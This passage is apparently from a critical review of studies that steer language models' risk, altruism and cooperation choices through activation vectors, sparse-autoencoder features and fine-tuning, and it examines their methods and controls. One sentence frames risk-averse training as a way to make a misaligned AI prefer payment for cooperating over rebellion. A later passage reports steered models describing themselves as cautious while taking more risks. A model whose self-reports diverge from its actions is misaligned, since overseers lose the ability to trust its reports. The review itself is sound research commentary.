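where π is a positive number for how strongly it favours each gamble. Statisticians call this the Barker acceptance rule. Suppose that π is 1 for the gamble Gemma holds and 3 for the new one. Gemma then switches 75% of the time, and from the better gamble it would switch back 25% of the time. Moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends three times as long at the better gamble, because 1 × 0.75 = 3 × 0.25. The same holds for every pair, so in the long run the time spent at each gamble is proportional to π.

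The rule is equivalent to the logit model of choice, with utility equal to the logarithm of π. It therefore assumes that the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. Zhu and colleagues do not check this assumption against Gemma's choices. The method also requires choices to be somewhat inconsistent. If an agent always took the better gamble, the chain would move towards a guaranteed $100 and stay there, so it would provide little information beyond the agent's favourite gamble.

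### Reading risk preference from the chain

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the possible gambles form a triangle with a guaranteed outcome at each corner. After smoothing, the chain gives an estimate of π across the triangle. Comparing π between gambles with the same expected value reveals attitudes to risk. A sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing are both worth $50 on average, so a higher π for the sure $50 indicates risk aversion and an equal π indicates risk neutrality.

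Expected utility theory makes a sharp prediction about this picture. A gamble's expected utility is

p₁₀₀ × u($100) + p₅₀ × u($50) + p₀ × u($0)

which is linear in the probabilities. Gambles with equal utility must therefore lie on straight, parallel lines, whatever the shape of u, and gambles with equal π must lie on the same lines. In cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people actually choose, the lines curve and fan out because people distort probabilities.

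Gemma's preferences resembled neither pattern, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that language models may need descriptive theories of their own. But the comparison was qualitative and used only one set of parameters for prospect theory. The chain is also less informative than 3,000 independent samples, because it repeats the same gamble whenever Gemma keeps its current one. An agent that maximises expected utility with some noise might produce a similarly irregular pattern, and simulating 3,000 of its choices would show how irregular that pattern is.

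### From preferences to a steering vector

The next step connects the estimated preferences with activations. Zhu and colleagues showed Gemma one gamble at a time, asked for a single word on how much it appealed, and recorded the residual stream. At each layer they fitted a linear regression that predicts a gamble's estimated preference y from its activation h. They used the Lasso, which chooses weights w and an offset b to minimise

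Σ (y − b − w·h)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

up to a scaling of the first sum. The second sum penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which makes the regression less likely to fit coincidences in the data. The weights, scaled to length one, are the steering vector. Adding it with a positive multiplier should make Gemma more risk-seeking, and a negative multiplier should make it more risk-averse.

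That expectation goes beyond what the regression measures. The value y reflects how much Gemma favours a gamble, and any agent that wants money favours gambles with a higher expected value. Even a risk-neutral model would therefore yield a vector that tracks how good a gamble looks, and adding it might make every gamble look better. A regression on preferences among gambles of equal expected value would isolate attitudes to risk better.

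The researchers built two other vectors for comparison. One replaces the chain with certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent values as much as the gamble, and it falls below the expected value if the agent is risk-averse. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through an agent with the utility function −e^(−0.01x) for x dollars. It values an even chance of $100 or nothing at

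−100 × ln(0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5) ≈ $38

compared with an expected value of $50.

Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma about the gambles used in the chain and repeated the regression, but their prompt gave Gemma $100 and asked for the most it would pay to play. That buying price equals the certainty equivalent for the agent above, but not for every agent. For example, someone with $100 and logarithmic utility would accept about $41 in place of the gamble but would pay only about $38 for it. Gemma's answers also showed its preferences in less detail than the chain did.

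The other vector is computed from single words instead of choices. It is the average activation for 20 risk words, such as "peril" and "volatility", minus the average for 19 safety words, such as "shelter" and "prudence". This is a rather weak baseline, because isolated words do not involve a decision and the lists put "loss" with risk and "gain" with safety, which mixes risk with bad outcomes. A comparison with contrastive pairs of complete answers, which Mráz and Shenk used for time preference, would be a better test of whether measuring behaviour first is worth the effort.

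### Four test gambles

To test the vectors, the researchers offered Gemma four choices from the literature on human risk-taking:

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Gamble's expected value | Typical human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | $3,200 | Sure win |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | $5 | Gamble |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$3,200 | Gamble |
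| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$5 | Sure loss |

A risk-neutral agent takes the first gamble, because its expected value of $3,200 is more than the sure $3,000. An agent whose utility is the square root of the money won takes the sure sum, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × √4,000 ≈ 50.6 and the sure sum has a utility of √3,000 ≈ 54.8. This agent's certainty equivalent for the gamble is 50.6², or about $2,560. Fairly mild risk aversion is therefore enough to reverse the choice.

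The researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma gave to the tokens "A" and "B" under steering. Their steerability score is

(1/4) Σ (p₊(zᵢ) − p₋(zᵢ))

where p₊ is the probability of choosing the risky option in problem i with a multiplier of +900, and p₋ is the same probability at −900. If steering took the probability for the first gamble from 0.3 at −900 to 0.9 at +900, that problem would contribute 0.6 to the sum. A score of 1 would mean complete control over all four choices.

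Subtracting the two probabilities cancels out disturbances that push choices the same way under either sign. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports such a disturbance in Gemma 3 4B. The paper identifies a direction that separates settled gains and losses from those still on paper, a distinction that affects how much risk people take next. Steering by +50 along this direction raised the average wager by about 7 Swiss francs, which might have been reported as an effect if steering by −50 had not also raised it, by about 12. The median change was zero both times.

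Both vectors that Zhu and colleagues derived from behaviour moved Gemma's choices in the intended directions, while the word-list vector had little effect. The behaviour-derived vectors worked best at layer 39 and the word-list vector at layer 41, the model's last layer.

The size of these effects is hard to judge because the researchers picked each vector's best layer by its score on the same four gambles they then reported. Picking the maximum over many layers exaggerates the effect, and they could have avoided this by choosing the layer on some gambles and testing it on others. But the word-list vector had the same advantage and still failed, so the selection doesn't explain the difference between the methods.

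The order of the options is a more serious worry. In the prompt that the paper prints, the gamble is option A and the sure sum is option B. If all four test prompts used this order, a vector that merely made "A" more likely would score as well as one that made Gemma more risk-seeking. A vector added at layer 39 could easily just make "A" more likely, because only a few layers remain before the output. Repeating the test with the options swapped would distinguish between the two effects.

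The evidence that the vectors control choices comes from one model and four gambles. A replication on the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct does not add to it, because that model chose the risky option with 100% probability in all four and none of the vectors changed its choices much. A model that always answered "A" would produce the same result if the gamble always came first.

The multiplier is also difficult to interpret. Adding 900 times a unit vector may be a small or a large change, depending on how long the activations are at that layer, and Zhu and colleagues report only the multiplier. They also compare their vectors with each other but not with a random vector of the same length.

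### Ratings of everyday risks

The researchers also tested whether the vectors changed how risky Gemma judged real activities to be. They asked it to rate 150 events, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses, from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky). The vectors again changed the answers, but the ranking of the methods depended on the model and the direction of steering:

| Model | Steering | Strongest effect | Middle | Weakest |
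|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Towards risk | Markov chain | Certainty equivalent | Word lists |
| Gemma-2-9B | Away from risk | Markov chain | Word lists | Certainty equivalent |
| Gemma-2-2B | Towards risk | Markov chain | Word lists | Certainty equivalent |
| Gemma-2-2B | Away from risk | Markov chain | Word lists | Certainty equivalent |

In the paper's own statistical tests on the ratings, the certainty-equivalent vector did worse than the word lists in three of the four comparisons. This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that both behaviour-derived vectors consistently outperformed the word lists in every domain. The chain-derived vector came first in all four comparisons, though its lead over the certainty-equivalent vector was small when Gemma-2-9B was steered towards risk (t(149) = 2.41, which corresponds to a two-sided p ≈ 0.017). The ratings are good evidence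 for the Markov chain method, but not for the general claim that starting from behaviour is better.

The best layers for steering ratings were earlier than the best layers for steering choices. For ratings, they were layer 8 for the chain-derived vector, 28 for the certainty-equivalent vector and 2 for the word lists. Zhu and colleagues compare this with evidence that perception precedes decision in the human brain. However, layers 8 and 28 are far apart for two vectors that are supposed to capture the same preference. Activations also tend to grow through a network, as Mráz and Shenk measured in Qwen3-32B. If they also grow in Gemma, a multiplier of 900 is larger relative to the activations in early layers, which could by itself make steering more effective there.

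The researchers fitted a separate vector at every layer. The layer 39 vector steered choices best and the layer 8 vector steered ratings best, so the result does not show that one direction governs both.

Even the two behaviour-derived vectors differ from each other. Their correlation is −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. At layer 1 they point in largely opposite directions, so steering towards risk with one vector mostly means steering towards caution as measured by the other. Both regressions used the same activations, so the difference comes entirely from how the researchers asked Gemma about its preferences. At layer 41, each vector still accounts for only about 41% of the variance in the other.

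In a final test, Gemma completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". Under the chain-derived vector, stealing a cable connection was a "slightly more minor offense" at +900 and "not ethical" at −900. But cheating on an exam was "a very bad idea" at +900 and "wrong" at −900, which does not suggest a greater appetite for risk at +900.

### Later tests of vectors built from choices

Google has released Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 since Gemma 2, but the closest later test uses the same Gemma-2-9B, along with Llama-3.1-8B. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had the models play a slot machine that returns 90 cents per dollar on average. After adjusting for the money left and the number of rounds played, they averaged the activations from the quarter of rounds with the boldest bets and did the same for the quarter with the most cautious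 bets. They used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector.

Adding this vector at layers 16 to 21 of Gemma made the model bet a larger share of its money. Removing the activations' component along the vector lowered that share by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma and 5.2 in Llama. The largest vector added was 9% of the activations' usual length, and random vectors of the same size had no comparable effect. The small size and the random-vector control make this result easier to trust than the one with multipliers of 900, although Lee and colleagues also chose the layers where steering worked best.

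They found that a second direction, which a regression used to predict how aggressively the models would bet, did not change the bets. This complicates the earlier result, because the vectors of Zhu and colleagues are also regression weights. The two studies used different layers, tasks and kinds of regression, so they do not contradict each other outright. A direct comparison would test the Lasso weights against the difference in average activations between the gambles that Gemma most and least preferred in the Markov chain.

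In October 2026, a larger comparison tested nine ways of building a risk vector. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the player turns over cards for gains but risks hitting a loss card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that pays more the larger it gets, until it bursts. The models also filled in two questionnaires, one on personality and one on their willingness to take risks. The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors:

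| Source of the vector | Median effect on choices | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 of these units. Neither kind of description had an effect that large on choices in any of 40 combinations of method, model and task. This supports the main contrast in the 2025 study, that vectors from a model's own choices steer its choices better than vectors from texts about risk. Vectors from task instructions seemed to move both, but they kept only 32% of their effect on choices after the researchers removed directions for superficial cues such as large quantities, compared with 74% for vectors from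 the models' own choices.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that these vectors capture a general risk preference. A vector built from choices in one task had only 7% as much effect in the other. Lee and colleagues found more transfer between their gambling games, but only seven of ten combinations moved as predicted, short of the eight they had set in advance as the threshold for success. A vector fitted to gambles over $0, $50 and $100 might therefore have little effect beyond similar gambles.

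Kocielnik and colleagues could also make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, by adding a choice vector and a questionnaire vector with opposite signs. The model's self-descriptions and choices moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A change in a steered model's self-reported attitude to risk is therefore poor evidence that its choices have changed.

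### Setting a chosen degree of risk aversion

Steering is attractive because its strength can vary continuously. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), the model chooses between a stock-market fund and US Treasury bonds. Both prompts and steering made it more risk-averse, but steering did so more gradually. The steering used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that prompts meant to induce fear often produced extreme caution, with Qwen3-8B almost never gambling in some settings. But the results varied between model families, and in one version of Olmo3-7B, prompts separated the emotions more cleanly than steering did.

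A steering multiplier is not measured in units of risk aversion, so an experimenter cannot tell from a multiplier of 900 what certainty equivalent the model will have. Fine-tuning can instead target a specific utility function. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trained models on choices that particular utility functions recommend, and the models learned to match attitudes ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking.

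Dhoot and colleagues trained four newer models, two from the Qwen family and two Gemma 4 models, towards the utility function −e^(−0.01x). They wanted to make models risk-averse because a misaligned but risk-averse AI might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating rather than gamble on rebellion. They put a description of a risk-averse character in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained another copy to respond the same way without the prompt. The training used open-ended situations, but the models also became more risk-averse on multiple-choice gambles, which were not in the training data. The larger Gemma model became more cautious than intended on every gamble close to the point of indifference.

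The training also had small effects on the models' DTBench answers, lowering agreement with EDT in all four models and raising agreement with CDT in three. Dhoot and colleagues think a small move towards CDT suits a risk-averse agent. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the choices of many copies of itself, each facing an independent gamble, may expect wins and losses to average out and so become nearly neutral towards risk.

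That concern does not apply to the exact utility function they trained for, if the agent cares about the copies' combined winnings. For n independent copies of a gamble X, with α = 0.01, the certainty equivalent of the total is

−(1/α) × ln((E[e^(−αX)])ⁿ) = n × CE(X)

A hundred gambles, each with a 50% chance of winning $100, are therefore worth about $3,800 to this agent, or $38 each, the same as one gamble alone. With other utility functions, the average value per gamble can rise towards $50 as the number of copies grows. An evidential agent and a causal agent with identical utilities could then choose differently when offered the same gamble, and an experimenter who ignored the copies would mistake this for a difference in risk preference.

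## Steering generosity and cooperation in economic games

The gambles that Zhu and colleagues gave Gemma put only the chooser's money at stake. Economic games add another player, which makes a steered choice harder to interpret. If a model gives more money away after an experimenter adds a vector to its activations, the vector may have changed how much the model values the other player's payoff, what it expects the other player to do, or merely how likely it is to write a particular word.

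### Three explanations for one transfer

In the trust game, a player starts with $10 and may send some of it to a partner. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the partner decides how much to return. Two quite different players would send everything:

- An altruist expects nothing back but values each dollar her partner gets at 40 cents. Sending $10 gives the partner $30, which is worth $12 to her.
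- An investor cares only about her own money but expects $12 back.

If the altruist had valued her partner's dollars at 30 cents each, or the investor had expected only $9 back, sending the money would have been worth $9 to either of them, and both would have kept their $10. Steering could therefore produce the same change in behaviour by changing either a preference or a belief. It could also just raise the probability of the token "10", much as Zhu and colleagues' vectors might have done for the letter "A".

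Other questions, asked under the same steering, can help to tell these explanations apart:

| Test | Changed preference | Changed belief | Pull towards a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how much the partner will return | No change | Higher forecast | Depends on the number |
| Triple the gift but allow no return | More giving | No change | More giving |
| Ask how much the player keeps, not sends | Still favours the partner | Still favours the partner | Effect reverses |

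In the dictator game, a common economic game, the recipient makes no decision and so can't give anything back. If steering makes a model give more, the reason can't be a higher expected return, but steering could still have changed the model's preferences or biased it towards answering with a particular number.

### Vectors for the dictator's sex

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, used a dictator game to study how a description of the player affects giving. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could give a stranger up to $20, and under some instructions could also take up to $20. Ma randomised the instructions, the player's sex and age, and whether the player and the stranger would meet afterwards. Of 1,000 unsteered answers, Ma kept the 571 in which the model correctly calculated what each player would end up with. The model gave half in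 65% of these and nothing in the rest.

Instructions that allowed only giving multiplied the odds of a gift by 2.9, and a future meeting multiplied them by 2.3. Describing the player as female multiplied the odds by only 1.24, and this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.256).

To build a vector for sex, Ma subtracted the average activation for male players from the average for female players and removed the parts that overlapped with the other variables. Call the result v. Ma also built a decision vector d, the average activation when the model gave $10 minus the average when it gave nothing. The steering then added only the part of v that lies along d:

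h′ = h + α × (v·d / |d|²) × d

The fraction in brackets is a single number, so the added vector always points along d or directly against it. Steering "towards female" in this way therefore means steering towards a $10 gift. Using a vector for age would also add a vector along this line, at a different strength, so the intervention is not specific to the player's sex, although Ma argues that it is.

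Even d may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, because it points in almost the same direction as the vector for the give-or-take instructions. The model gave more often when the instructions allowed only giving, so the $10 average includes more of those prompts than the $0 average does.

Ma tried 61 steering strengths at each of 31 layers, a total of 1,891 interventions with 1,000 trials each, and measured how strongly the player's sex then predicted giving. The effect of sex was significant in 320 interventions (17%). In 315 of these, female players gave more often, even when Ma had steered away from "female". Steering strength was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect (|r| < 0.05).

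These results are close to what we would expect if steering had not changed the effect of sex. The unsteered coefficient was 0.21, and its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.19. If the true coefficient had stayed at 0.21, chance variation alone would have made about a fifth of the 1,891 results significant, nearly all of them positive. Steering did have other effects, since the model passed the arithmetic check more often, in an average of 615 out of 1,000 trials. But the study gives little evidence that steering controlled how the player's sex affects giving.

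As a control, Ma checked whether steering also changed the effects of the other variables, and in 284 of the 320 significant cases it did not. This check cannot show that the steering caused the effect of sex. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would be more informative. Ma added only the part of v along d, partly to avoid changing how the model justified its choice, but did not measure the model's stated reasons.

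### Altruism vectors in six games

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector from Qwen 2.5-7B's written answers to moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas, and Qwen answered each under five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs with a clear contrast. The vector is the average difference in activations between the altruistic and self-interested answers, at layer 20 of 28. Sun and Zhang multiplied it by a strength β and added it to Qwen's activations while the model played six games.

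In the dictator game, Qwen gave away $15 of its $100 without steering and up to $55 at β = 3. Steering also raised its offers in the ultimatum game and in an "apology" game, where Qwen had previously cost the other player $100 and could pay compensation. Negative steering had weaker effects. Qwen became slightly more selfish as β fell to −2, but below that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose.

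Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Part of the asymmetry could have a simpler cause, since a model that gives $15 can give at most $15 less but up to $85 more. This limit doesn't explain why offers rose under strong negative steering. But at high strengths in either direction, Qwen's answers became less coherent, with reasons that didn't match its choices and occasional switches between English and Chinese.

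Unlike Ma, Sun and Zhang asked for a short justification with each choice. In the dictator game, the reasons and the choices moved together:

| Average uses per answer | β = −3 | β = 0 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utility" | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "kind" | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The vector changed Qwen's whole argument, so it is less likely to have simply pushed Qwen towards one number. But the vector came from texts that argued for altruism or self-interest, so it could have made Qwen write in that style, with the choice following from the argument.

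In other games, steering affected the model's stated reasons and its choices differently. Between β = 0 and β = 5 in the apology game, the altruism ratings tripled, but the amount offered rose by only half. In trust games with a partner who had previously returned nothing, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector, built in the same way, made Qwen's answers sound more forgiving but its choices less so, and an experimenter who read only the justifications would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Qwen wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30.

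Sun and Zhang acknowledge that using GPT-4.1-mini to rate the answers, extract the choices and help select the training texts could introduce shared biases. The dollar amounts are more reliable evidence than the ratings. A random vector would again be a useful control, particularly at steering strengths where Qwen starts to lose coherence.

Sun and Zhang also tried to separate preferences from beliefs. They built another vector from texts describing an expectation that other people would be altruistic or selfish, then asked Qwen to predict how much the other player would give it. This vector changed the predictions more than the original altruism vector did, and more consistently in the intended direction, so the two vectors are at least partly distinct. But the comparison only measured Qwen's predictions, so it is still unclear how much of the extra giving in the trust game came from expecting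 a higher return.

### Features for "green" and "blue"

A sparse autoencoder offers a third source of directions. The experimenter doesn't have to write contrasting texts, but can choose from thousands of features that the autoencoder has already separated. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, did this for an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the players meet repeatedly. The prompt described two investment projects:

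| | Partner chooses green | Partner chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses green | $5 each | Model $0, partner $7 |
| Model chooses blue | Model $7, partner $0 | $3 each |

Green is therefore cooperation and blue is defection. Chojnacki supplied each of the 64 possible histories of three rounds and read the probability of the token "blue" in the fourth. The models were Gemma-2B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, in which other researchers have looked for a general direction for cooperation. In Gemma-2B, Chojnacki tested the 2,339 features that were active somewhere in the prompt, out of 16,384, at strengths where the model still answered "green" or "blue". Some of the largest effects were:

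| Feature | Model | Defection when added | Defection when subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green" | Gemma-2B | 23% | 95% |
| "Blue" | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% |
| Environment | Gemma-2-2B | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama-3-8B | 42% | 95% |

Chojnacki included the colour features as a sanity check, and they worked as expected. They also show how much steering can change choices by promoting a word. Adding "green" instead of subtracting it cut defection by 72 percentage points, presumably without making Gemma care more about its partner. The sacrifice feature had a smaller effect, 47 points, and was also active on text about hope, victims and opposition to violence. Green was the cooperative project in all the prompts. If an experimenter swapped the colours, a feature for cooperation would favour "blue", while one that promoted the word "green" would increase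 defection.

The features' names predicted their effects poorly. A feature named for the environment had a large effect in two models, while one named for trust, which was not active in the prompt, changed defection by only three points. With more than two thousand features to choose from, some would have large effects for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

Chojnacki's main result comes from steering Llama-3-8B with a layer-25 feature for good or bad faith. The main text gives defection rates of 47% when he added the feature and 75% when he subtracted it, but the appendix reverses the two figures, so it is unclear whether adding the feature makes the model cooperate more or less. The reported 28-point reduction in defection is the difference between the two steered conditions. Without steering, Llama defected about 70% of the time, so steering reduced defection by at most about 23 points.

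Chojnacki read only the next token, so the experiment has no stated reasons to compare with the choices. Beliefs also matter less here than in the trust game, because in a single round a causal agent that cares only about its own money will choose blue whatever it believes about its partner.

Beliefs about the partner's choice matter to a player who cares somewhat about the partner. Suppose she values the partner's dollar at 50 cents. If she expects green, choosing green is worth $5 + $2.50 = $7.50 to her, compared with $7 for blue. If she expects blue, choosing green is worth $3.50 and blue $4.50. She therefore cooperates if she thinks her partner is more than two-thirds likely to choose green. A self-interested evidential agent could also cooperate if it thought its partner's choice was more than 78% likely to match its own. In an iterated game, a player may also choose green in the hope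 of future cooperation. A choice of green is therefore consistent with several combinations of values, beliefs and decision theories.

### A random comparison and a placebo

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, also used a sparse autoencoder, with more controls. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dictator-game prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49.1% of its money when the word was "generous" and 22.1% when it was "selfish". They then selected 2,048 features whose activation differed consistently between generous and selfish prompts across nine pairs of wordings.

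The researchers tested the features by copying activations from the selfish run into the generous one. Replacing a group of features that are most active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing an equally large random group of the other features among the 2,048 lowered it by only 0.6 points. This is a demanding comparison because the random features also differed between the generous and selfish prompts.

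Zhang and colleagues next combined the features into a steering vector for each of the middle layers and applied these vectors under a prompt that described the player neutrally. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. The same vectors left the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles almost unchanged, so steering didn't disturb numerical answers in general.

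That placebo doesn't rule out the possibility that steering made particular numbers more likely. The logit lens showed that some of the features promoted tokens such as "split", "50" and "zero", and the model had to answer with a whole number and no explanation. In the puzzles, 0 and 50 were not plausible answers, so a moderate increase in their probability might not have changed the model's answers.

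Results from the ultimatum game are also evidence against a simple preference for the other player's welfare. Positive steering raised the proposer's offers, as altruism would, but it also raised the lowest offer the responder would accept. A responder who cared more about the proposer's money should have accepted lower offers, since a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Both results are consistent with either a preference for equal splits or a bias towards answering "50".

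### Asking for the forecast separately

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned a model instead of steering it, but their tests would work equally well with steering. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about the people who use AI chatbots. One copy's documents described users as mostly wanting to help others, and another's described them as mostly wanting to exploit others. Both copies then played the $10 trust game, and in a separate conversation each forecast how much it would get back if it sent everything.

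With no information about the partner's past, the copy trained on exploitative users expected less back and sent less to people, as we would expect if training had changed its beliefs. But a lower expected return cannot explain why it also sent less to a chatbot user who had returned money generously in ten earlier exchanges. Both copies expected to get about $15 back from this partner, though the copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and the other sent only $3.70.

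Kumar and colleagues also replaced the partner's decision with a random device that had the same record of returns. After ten exploitative exchanges, the copy trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 when a person controlled the return and $7.19 when the device did. Because the other participant still received whatever the device did not return, a general reluctance to enrich that participant would have reduced both transfers. The copy may have objected to being exploited by a person, or it may have assumed that a random device's past returns do little to predict its next one. Asking the copy to forecast the device's return would help to distinguish a preference from a belief here too.

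When nothing could be returned, the copy trained on helpful users gave more to a chatbot user on average, although the other copy's gifts varied considerably between training runs. This suggests that the training affected more than expected repayment. The same tests would suit Sun and Zhang's two vectors. If the altruism vector raised gifts that could not be repaid without changing the forecasts, and the expectations vector raised the forecasts without changing those gifts, Qwen would have separate directions for how much it values another player's money and how much it expects to get back.

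## Cooperation and defection inside Llama-3-8B

In Chojnacki's experiment, adding a feature for the word "green" made a model choose the green project, which happened to be the cooperative one. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) argue that the words "cooperate" and "defect" influence models in a similar way in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They recorded the choices of four models, read the activations of three, and intervened on one, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They conclude that the two words trigger a late push towards cooperation, which hides the models' ability to play the Nash equilibrium.

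Llama-3-8B's choices are clear and easy to reproduce, but the evidence about what causes them inside the model is much weaker. The researchers have also corrected several errors in earlier versions of the paper, most of them in that evidence.

### Nash distance

In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds, and each saw the full history before it moved. The prompt instructed the model to maximise its own total payoff over many rounds and stated that the Nash equilibrium was for both to defect.

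Nash distance compares how often the players chose each action with the frequencies in the nearest equilibrium. Let μ_A and μ_B be the observed frequencies for players A and B, and let σ_A and σ_B be the frequencies in an equilibrium. Then

d = min ‖(μ_A − σ_A, μ_B − σ_B)‖

where the minimum is over all the game's equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A cooperates in a share a of the rounds and B in a share b, this becomes

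d = √(2a² + 2b²)

The distance is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. If each cooperates in one round out of 50, it is 0.04.

The Nash distance ignores the order of the moves. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so in equilibrium both choose at random. When the three larger models always took their most probable answer, each alternated between the two actions in step with its copy. For two of these models, player A won all 50 rounds, yet the Nash distance was zero because each player had used both actions equally often.

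### The split between the models

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested three kinds of prompt: one that asked only for an action, one that asked for a chain of thought first, and one that allowed private reasoning on a "scratchpad". They played 15 games of 50 rounds with Llama-3-8B in each condition and 10 with each larger model. The average Nash distances, with standard deviations, were:

| Model | Action only | Chain of thought | Scratchpad |
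|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.75 | 0.84 ± 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.29 | 1.34 ± 0.54 |

When asked only for an action, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every game, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. The same split appeared when the models always gave their most probable answer. Size might explain the difference, but the study included only one small model.

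A chain of thought made the larger models defect much more. Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting. Qwen2.5-32B's standard deviation is larger than its average, which suggests most of its games ended near mutual defection and a few stayed near full cooperation. The scratchpad had less predictable effects and made Llama-3-8B cooperate more.

The researchers describe full cooperation as a complete failure to play Nash, which is true of a single round but not necessarily of a long game. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting at once is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more, so two players who cooperate throughout can be in equilibrium if the game will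 probably continue. If the players knew which round was last, they could reason backwards from it and defect from the start, but the printed prompts do not say when the game ends.

Over 50 rounds, two constant cooperators earn 150 points each and two constant defectors earn 50. The larger models therefore did better at the goal in their prompt. Their cooperation isn't evidence for EDT or FDT, because the prompts refer to the other player only as an "opponent", not as a copy of the model.

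Games between different models also suggest that the larger ones respond to what the other player does. Across all 12 ordered pairings, the larger models kept cooperating with each other but stopped cooperating when paired with Llama-3-8B. A player that returns cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection would do the same. The paper calls this a contagious collapse in "mixed-model populations", but each game had only two players, so the result doesn't show defection spreading from one partner to a third player.

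Models' choices can also depend on which player they are. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to meet, but A prefers the opera and B prefers football. When asked only for an action, copies that coordinated almost always chose the opera, even though B's prompt showed that football gave B a higher payoff. The opera was also listed first, so the models might have favoured either A or the first option. Option order might also have affected choices in the prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt lists "Cooperate" before "Defect".

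### A late rise towards cooperation

To study the model's activations, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos wrote artificial histories of 5 to 24 rounds. In 50 prompts, both players had always defected. In 50 matching prompts, the opponent had always cooperated instead. The researchers applied the logit lens at the last token of the mutual-defection prompts. After each layer, they compared the probabilities of the two action words, rescaled to add up to 1.

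In Llama-3-8B, "Defect" was more probable than "Cooperate" from layer 0 to layer 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose steeply and peaked at 0.952 in layer 30, the second-to-last layer. It fell to 0.393 in the last layer, so the model's final output favoured defection. The researchers call the rise a "cooperative override" and the drop a "final correction".

The same late rise appeared in Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but those models ended at 0.821 and 0.589. The final values fit the models' choices of action in one respect, since Llama-3-8B, which defects, ends below one half and the other two, which cooperate, end above it. The paper also claims that the size of the final correction ranks the models in the same order as their behaviour with a chain of thought. Its results contradict this, because Llama-3-70B has the most cooperative final value of the three but defects most consistently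 when it reasons first.

The base version of Llama-3-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, also showed the rise. Its probability of cooperation passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 and never fell back. This suggests that the tendency to cooperate comes from the original training text and that instruction training reduces it. However, this comparison used an older procedure, which the researchers have since replaced for the main results.

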